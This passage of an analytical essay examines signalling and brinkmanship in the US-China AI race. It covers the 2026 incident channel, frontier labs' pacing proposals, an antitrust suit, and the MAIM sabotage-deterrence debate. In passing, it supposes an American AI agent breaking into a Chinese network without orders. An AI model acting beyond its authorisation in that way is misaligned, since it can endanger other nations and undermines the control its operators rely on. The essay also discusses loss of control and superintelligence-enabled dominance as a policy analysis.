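| Sunk cost | At once | None | Mobilising troops | Spending money now to make AI models obey published rules |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Maintaining a military base abroad | Continuing to pay for that work |
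| Reducible cost | At once | The state recovers some of it by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Placing assets with a third party, which returns them if the state keeps its promise |

Sunk costs can demonstrate resolve because a state that cares more about a dispute will give up more to win it. They are poor signals of restraint because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack before its AI is ready, since it can then dominate its rivals.

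To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose both kinds of state value avoiding an attack at 20, and the aggressive kind values later dominating its rivals at a further 100.

- If the signal has a sunk cost of 15, both kinds will pay it, and rivals learn nothing.
- If it has a sunk cost of 30, only the aggressive state will pay, so the signal suggests the opposite of what it was meant to show.
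- If the state loses 30 only when it breaks its promise, the restrained state pays nothing, but the aggressive one still gains 70 by breaking it.
- If the state loses 120 when it breaks its promise, even the aggressive state does better to keep it.

So the penalty has to depend on later behaviour and exceed the gain from cheating. Patell and Guest think powerful AI makes this especially difficult for two reasons. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish one. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change when new leaders take office or when dominance comes within reach.

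One of their more speculative suggestions is to put many American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American developers could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A dominant United States might try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to act against the host and its adversary at the same time.

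Patell and Guest also consider making the feared action impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help dominate other countries. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse such requests reliably. An adversary would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems without the restriction.

A government practising brinkmanship has to signal both resolve and restraint. If it threatens to drop safeguards until a rival lifts an export ban, it must convince the rival that it will carry out the threat and that it will restore the safeguards afterwards. Some signals of resolve make it harder to believe that the government will restore them. Building an enormous data centre would show that it was serious about racing, but would also give it a reason to keep racing after it had won the concession.

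The problem is smaller for a modest bargain. Patell and Guest mainly worry about a state that may become powerful enough to dominate everyone else, whereas a government that broke a promise to restore one safeguard might gain only a few months. An ordinary penalty, such as reinstating the export ban, could be enough to deter that. Even when dominance is at stake, they think reassurance is more feasible if adversaries doubt that AI can bring it, or that the United States would abuse it.

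### The US-China dialogue on AI

Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", because a government gives up nothing by making them. But they think regular talks can help with the type shift problem by showing whether a government's aims are changing. The United States and China took a step toward such talks in September 2026.

Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before President Xi Jinping visited the White House. American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. After Xi's visit, both governments announced the dialogue and a separate channel for reporting incidents.

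The American and Chinese announcements used different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising a "communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council called them "AI incidents". The two governments apparently meant the same thing, but many researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, so the American wording could cause confusion about which incidents to report.

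On November 10 Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

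Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But on the same day, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

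Lonergan considers the dialogue and the incident channel confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and accidental escalation less likely. They include no enforcement or verification and do not restrain either country's AI development.

The incident channel would be most useful after an accident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it to, much as Johnson explained the aircraft in 1967. This would make brinkmanship harder, because a rival that can check what happened has less reason to fear that events will get out of control. A government could also use the channel to threaten its rival, but the rival might then doubt the next genuine warning.

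BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. This put pressure on China by withholding chips, not by making AI more dangerous.

### What the companies have offered one another

AI companies have exchanged more detailed proposals than the two governments, mostly in public. In June 2026 Anthropic published a post calling for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz attributes the post to co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, head of the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls this an extremely complex process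 of AI arms control.

The condition reflects the pressure competitors put on one another. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July 2026, employees of frontier companies warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing down together did not yet exist.

In September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its competitors did. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf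 also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. A competitor might suspect that a leader asking everyone to slow down is trying to protect its lead.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then suggested a way to measure progress. Before a language model learns to be a useful assistant, it learns to predict text during pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, and perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI.

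On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability and requiring companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. In a commentary on the piece, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there were no limits.

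Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thought loss was a useful research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so it leaves out much of what makes models capable. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

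Some of these steps are costly signals. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This is a sunk cost, because OpenAI can't take the information back. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The delay is a sunk cost, and the repeated waits are installment costs.

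By Patell and Guest's reasoning, a company that planned to race later might make the same sacrifices to get its competitors to relax. Anthropic also had its own reasons to delay, since it wanted to improve its security and its models' alignment. Its use of outside evaluators may be stronger evidence of restraint, because they could report a broken promise and so make breaking one more damaging to the company.

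### Conditional restraint and threats

These proposals are offers of conditional restraint rather than threats. Suppose two companies each add a 2% yearly risk. One offers to cut its risk to 1% if the other does the same. If the other refuses, both remain at 2%, and the offer has made nobody less safe. A company practising brinkmanship would instead threaten to raise its risk to 4% unless the other made a concession. If the other refused, the threatener would have to back down or make both less safe.

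An offer can still put pressure on a competitor, since a company that refuses may look reckless to its customers and staff. But that pressure comes from concern for its reputation, and the competitor faces no added danger.

The difference depends on what a company would have done if it had made no offer, and rivals may disagree about that. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. It supports coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei presents this as a way to reduce a shared danger, but officials in Beijing could see it as a demand that China slow down while the United States keeps its advantage in chips and continues to build.

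### The antitrust lawsuit

Companies also take a legal risk when they discuss slowing down. US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to delay a model, but an agreement to delay could be illegal even if its purpose was safety. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent the kind of pause Anthropic had suggested. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination would be legally challenging and need government support.

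On September 18, days after that essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

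The lawsuit is only an allegation, but it gives companies a reason to avoid the clearest signals. A competitor that hears "We will delay our next model by six weeks if you delay yours" knows exactly what to do and what it will get in return, but a plaintiff could use the statement as evidence of an agreement. It is safer for each company to announce its own policy and let the others draw their own conclusions. Pachocki's proposal took roughly this form, since each company would adopt the limits individually, though the law may not have been the reason.

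A threat would not necessarily be safer than an offer. If one company threatened to drop its safeguards unless a competitor delayed a model, and the competitor agreed, the result could still be an agreement to restrict competition.

The US government could remove much of this uncertainty. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Governments can also negotiate with each other and then regulate their own companies. An agreement between the US and China would avoid most of the legal difficulty, although it would take longer than a conversation between two chief executives.

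### Nuclear rivals misread signals too

Cold War signals were not always clear either. Soviet leaders may never have understood Nixon's secret alert in 1969, and Scali and Feklisov could not agree about which of them had made an offer over lunch. Even an official warning could fail to get through, as happened after the Cold War. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they established that the rocket was no threat.

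AI developers may even have some advantages in communicating. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that because private companies develop AI, some of its standards and testing practices are already public. Governments can refer to these in an agreement more easily than to classified weapons programmes.

Nuclear rivalry also eventually involved more than two powers. Britain, France and China all had nuclear weapons by 1964, and nine states have them now. Perry World House describes the United States, Russia and China as three nuclear "peers" and doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can be adapted to them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor.

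Extra nuclear states did not weaken a threat in quite the same way as extra AI developers would. The danger in October 1962 came mostly from one confrontation, and Kennedy and Khrushchev could end it by settling their dispute, regardless of what Britain did with its nuclear weapons. A bargain between two AI developers would leave the others working on systems that could cause the same catastrophe.

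The number of AI developers may also matter less than it seems, because a few companies and two states dominate the frontier. Suppose five of the eight equal developers were American and three were Chinese. If the US government could stop all five, the total yearly risk would fall from 14.9% to 5.9%. A threat or promise from Washington would then carry far more weight than one from a single company, but only if Beijing believed that the government could stop all five.

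## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that can't persuade a rival to drop an AI project might threaten to sabotage it. This looks more like nuclear brinkmanship than a threat to race does, because the sabotage could start a war between nuclear-armed states. In a 2023 magazine article that MIRI quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that member countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That threat would have enforced a treaty, whereas the best-known proposal since then begins with rivals threatening each other without one.

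### How MAIM would work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Their paper was called *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate and defend, runs as follows:

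1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might even escape nuclear retaliation. It could then dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't. If it lost control of the system instead, they would suffer too.
3. Those rivals would therefore threaten to disable the project before the state could complete it.
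4. They would be able to do so, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips.
5. The leading state would expect this and hold back.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

States would escalate in steps, starting by spying on each other's projects. If they found something alarming, they would move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. At each step the rival could still stop, and it would learn how far the threatening state was prepared to go.

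Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest ways to make these threats less dangerous. Rivals would discuss which projects they couldn't tolerate, agree on the order of escalation and accept inspections. They would avoid fortifying their projects in ways that looked like a drastic escalation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that the plan would put data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would last some years, until states could replace it with one they could verify.

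In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper does not make clear whether it is predicting this behaviour or recommending it. The original paper does both, and most of the objections are to the prediction.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two threats work differently. Under MAD, a state allows its rival to have nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate if the rival uses them, by which time it is too late to save its own cities. Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival's project before it is finished, and benefits from doing so because the project stops or slows down. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

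Deterrence theorists call a threat to make an action fail "denial" and a threat to retaliate for it "punishment". MIRI points out that denial is often more stable and less likely to escalate, but only if the action is almost certain to fail. The lower steps of MAIM are denial, while the last step, attacking targets unrelated to AI, is punishment.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which are whether a state could still retaliate after being hit, whether its retaliation would succeed, and whether the technology would stay under control.

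Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these comparisons apply standards for retaliation to prevention. A state that sabotages a project first doesn't need forces that can survive an attack. The victim also doesn't need to know who did it, because the project stops either way. Their reply answers the points about retaliation and attribution, but a preventive threat still needs a recognisable red line and a good chance of success.

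If sabotage destroys a data centre, only its owner loses it, but both sides suffer if the owner strikes back and the fighting spreads. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even a cyberattack on an American AI project might carry a risk of escalation. AI is what the two states are fighting over, as Cuba and Berlin were in the Cold War. Threatening to race raises the risk of AI catastrophe, whereas successful sabotage would probably lower it. The threat of sabotage puts pressure on the rival through the risk of war.

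### Whether superintelligence would bring dominance

In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, divided the prediction into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China making the threats:

- China would expect to lose its government or its standing as a great power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months.
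- The United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Wildeford and Delaney had given three reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. Progress might stay gradual, so that nobody gained a large lead. China might steal the model. Nuclear weapons might still deter a state with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the first point that the present gap of months is a poor guide to the gap after a recursion. They add that most leading companies plan to automate their research, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that this will fail.

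James Fearon makes the fullest case that nuclear deterrence would survive, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has about 7% of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads. Yet the United States can't safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. America's existing wealth doesn't change this, and an AI-driven economic boom wouldn't either, because a state can escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying almost all of its rival's weapons at once or building a nearly perfect defence.

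Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either a disarming attack or an effective missile defence. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse in full. In an invented example, if an attack required 1,000 independent steps to succeed and each had a 99.9% chance, the whole attack would succeed only about 37% of the time. A planner could build in spare capacity, but the other side could add decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. The other side could also look for ways round a missile defence.

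Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. In his view, conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction of risk, as in Powell's model, so a state that had lost the AI race could still compete by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. States would therefore have less to fear from losing the race, and less reason to risk war to avoid losing. If Fearon is right, MAIM is less necessary and less credible.

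Fearon admits to having no answer to some of the powers people imagine for superintelligence, such as controlling the minds of a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They also compare humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how people might defeat them.

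Governments would have to act on what they believed, whoever turned out to be right. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that expectations about AI affect the chance of war more than its real capabilities do. He advises a leading state not to exaggerate what its AI will be able to do, but notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate to attract investment.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

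States have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival would become too strong. Rendall and colleagues doubt they would do so over AI as things stand. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction would see little reason to fight over it. Sabotage might not work, and the two countries most likely to be involved, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop what they call "ostensibly harmless activity", and cite Wildeford and Delaney and a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash in support.

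Rendall and colleagues make an exception for cases where a rival could gain a decisive advantage. The United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a state might do so again to prevent such an advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's best AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

The history of nuclear weapons supports the doubt more than the exception. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building atomic or hydrogen bombs. Mowshowitz adds that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop its nuclear programme. Superintelligence is also much harder to identify than a nuclear weapon, so a government that wanted to avoid a confrontation over AI could more easily tell itself that nothing was happening.

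Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks without a special reason. They also reject the charge by Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and its rivals are defending themselves. But the two sides would have to agree on which projects were bids for dominance. If American leaders thought they were protecting an ordinary commercial data centre, they would treat an attack on it as aggression, even if Beijing called it defensive.

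A state would also struggle to choose when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a rival approaches superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which seems to justify a war. MIRI notes that AI already helps people do AI research, and that it will probably help a little more each year until people are hardly needed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter. For example, nobody knows exactly how damaging a cyberattack on America's power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out.

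The power grid is an easier case, though, because a large blackout is obvious and a foreign government has little reason to cause one in peacetime. Better AI models bring in money every year, so a company that stopped at the first hint of a red line would give up profits it could probably have earned safely. This gives companies a reason to keep going until the threat becomes specific.

A state that is behind might also prefer to wait. Mueller suggests that China could follow closely, copy American advances and hope to put them to better use. Sabotage would then destroy research that China wanted to steal. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, could be more dangerous, because they might choose outright war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting their rivals' models. Mueller, citing Burdette and Demelash, adds that a leading state that already had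 AGI might strike its competitors to keep its advantage.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Critics also doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner could rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, took part in tabletop exercises in which players represented the US and Chinese governments. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but he called this a limited sample.

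Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that protecting a project would take so much time and money that its owner would fall behind. Neither side has a real case on the necessary scale to support its view.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a different difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

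An invented example shows when this objection holds. Suppose a project would be worth 100 to its owner and would cost the rival 100 by letting the owner dominate it. Successful sabotage prevents both and costs the owner another 10 in wasted investment. A war would cost each side 1,000. Let m be the chance that sabotage succeeds and r the chance that it leads to war. If the owner continues and the rival attacks, the owner can expect

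100(1 − m) − 10m − 1,000r.

Stopping is worth 0, so the owner should stop if this is negative. Attacking is worth 100m − 1,000r to the rival, so its threat is credible only if that value is positive.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Risk of war that would make the owner stop | Highest risk of war the rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 8.0% |
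| 95% | None needed | 9.5% |

If there were no risk of war, sabotage would need at least a 91% chance of success to make the owner stop. If sabotage is less reliable, the owner will stop only if there is also enough risk of war, which makes the threat a form of brinkmanship. With a 50% chance of success, the threat works only if the risk of war is between 4.5% and 5%. With a 20% chance, it can't work, because any risk large enough to stop the owner is more than the rival would accept. But if the rival saw domination as a loss of 400 instead of 100, it would accept a risk of up to 8% even with a 20% chance of success, which is just enough to make the owner stop.

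Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and colleagues that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If rivals threaten to attack the riskiest kinds of research, the state may choose safer ones. It will also have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research. And if it ignores every warning, its rivals will at least know its intentions. These effects would slow and steer the race without ending it, and a state that became certain its rival would never stop might decide to go to war.

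The owner of the targeted project can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could protect its projects by committing itself to severe retaliation, though they call this risky. Retaliating in kind would be a weak deterrent because, as Mueller observes, a state losing the AI race might be glad to trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". To deter sabotage, the leading state would have to threaten something worse than an attack on the saboteur's own AI. Each side would then be trying to frighten the other with a wider war, as in Fearon's auction.

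Delaney thinks the United States would more likely than not give way. The American public doesn't put a high priority on AI dominance and would want to avoid a nuclear war. China would probably also agree to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to give way.

Delaney gives the first of the three claims a 70% probability, and each of the other two 60% if the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole prediction. The estimates are one person's judgments, and Delaney notes that the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. But they show how a threat that looks plausible at every stage can still be more likely to fail than to work.

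### Whether MAIM would make war less likely

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn that a state might attack too early because it has poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Arnold's doubts about detection, published in AI Frontiers, suggest the same danger. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger is real but attribute it to the AI race. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even if no one had written about MAIM, and that talks, inspections and an agreed order of escalation would make mistakes less likely.

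This is a fair defence of the talks and inspections, which would help under almost any policy, but a weaker defence of the threats. A government that has prepared attacks and announced when it would use them can act on a false report more quickly, and it may lose credibility if it holds back.

The advice to leave data centres vulnerable has a similar drawback. Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project: protect it, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the potential attacker. A state that leaves its project exposed reassures its rival, but it also makes an attack more likely to succeed. Mueller concludes that a state can't get the most out of both protection and vulnerability. Persuading private companies to leave their most valuable property exposed would also be difficult.

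According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular if a state needs inspections to find out whether its rival has crossed the line that would justify sabotage. The state could instead threaten something other than the suspect project, but that would be closer to blackmail, with a higher risk of war. MIRI prefers an earlier red line that outsiders can see more easily, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

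Miles Brundage, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, would respond to violations of agreed safety and security standards with lesser penalties first, such as trade restrictions, and reserve the threat of force for extreme violations. A state would then know what it had to do to avoid an attack. Under MAIM's more minimal forms, which need no treaty, it would have to infer that from warnings and the first acts of sabotage.

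### Coercive cooperation

Under most of these proposals, the threatener would accept the same limit it demands of the rival. In AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler calls this kind of pressure "coercive cooperation" and contrasts it with ordinary coercion, which seeks a concession that benefits only one side. The aim of coercive cooperation is to push a rival into an arrangement that would benefit both sides, when ignorance, mistrust or bureaucratic habit prevents the rival from choosing it. Drexler has in mind a world in which both states use advanced AI to build defences instead of offensive weapons. The rival would be welcome to apply the same pressure in return.

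Drexler illustrates the choice with these payoffs to one state:

| The state's choice | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 95 | −100 |
| Seek dominance | 100 | Uncertain, from −100 to 100 |

Drexler thinks informed and rational states would choose to cooperate if they had confidence in each other. The payoffs don't quite support this. If the uncertain outcome averages 0, a state does better by seeking dominance whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But a state gains only 5 by breaking a cooperative arrangement, so modest outside pressure could remove the temptation. If that pressure lowered the payoff from seeking dominance by more than 5, the game would become a trust dilemma.

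Mistrust would still be a large obstacle. A state should cooperate only if it is at least 95% sure that its rival will too when the penalty is 10, or 53% sure when the penalty is 50. Verification could help as much as pressure, by raising that confidence and by giving a state time to respond before it lost the full 100 to a betrayal. AI Prospects also concedes that the small gap between 95 and 100 reflects only material welfare and may understate how much leaders would enjoy crushing an adversary.

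Drexler suggests using warnings more than threats, a distinction that comes from Schelling. A threat is a promise to do something one would rather not do, such as starting a nuclear war over an ally. A warning is a statement of what one would do anyway, such as defending one's own territory. A state could warn its rival that an AI arms race might destroy them both, and that it would keep arming if the rival refused to cooperate. This would be easy to believe and less provocative than a threat of sabotage. But both states already face this danger, so it gives neither an advantage, and the warning would work mainly by changing the rival's mind about its own interests.

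A rival can more easily accept a demand for joint restraint than a demand for a one-sided concession. In Powell's terms, the rival loses less by submitting if the threatener accepts the same limits, so it should be willing to run less risk to avoid submitting. The threatener doesn't win the race this way, but it gains safety and perhaps time to catch up.

### How sabotage threats compare with the blockade of Cuba

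MAIM meets some of the requirements of brinkmanship better than a threat to race does. Both governments know what a nuclear war would do to them, so they don't need to agree about the probability of an AI catastrophe. But the rival has to believe that the threatener fears the project enough to attack it. Mowshowitz thinks one of the main ways MAIM could fail is that the threat is real but nobody believes it.

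Backing down would also reduce the danger more. If the owner stops its project, the rival loses its main reason to attack. Governments can also order their own forces and agencies to stop sabotage, without having to recall a released model or restrain a company that wants to continue. But the owner has to prove that it has stopped everywhere, including at sites its rival doesn't know about, and it will want proof that the rival isn't using the pause to get ahead. Neither side can verify a halt in research with photographs, as Kennedy could when Soviet crews removed the missiles from Cuba.

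How much time states have to respond depends on how fast a recursion would be. If it took months or years, they could escalate gradually and negotiate at each step, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. If it took days or weeks, as MIRI fears, a state might have to choose immediately between a major attack and doing nothing.

Finally, the project's owner has to know who is making the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it a strength of MAIM that it would work even if nobody could trace the sabotage. Untraceable sabotage can delay a project, but if an American laboratory suffered a series of unexplained failures, the United States would not know whether to negotiate with China or Russia, or whether the failures were sabotage at all. To obtain a concession, the saboteur would have to admit what it had done and say what it wanted, and the United States would then know whom to retaliate against.
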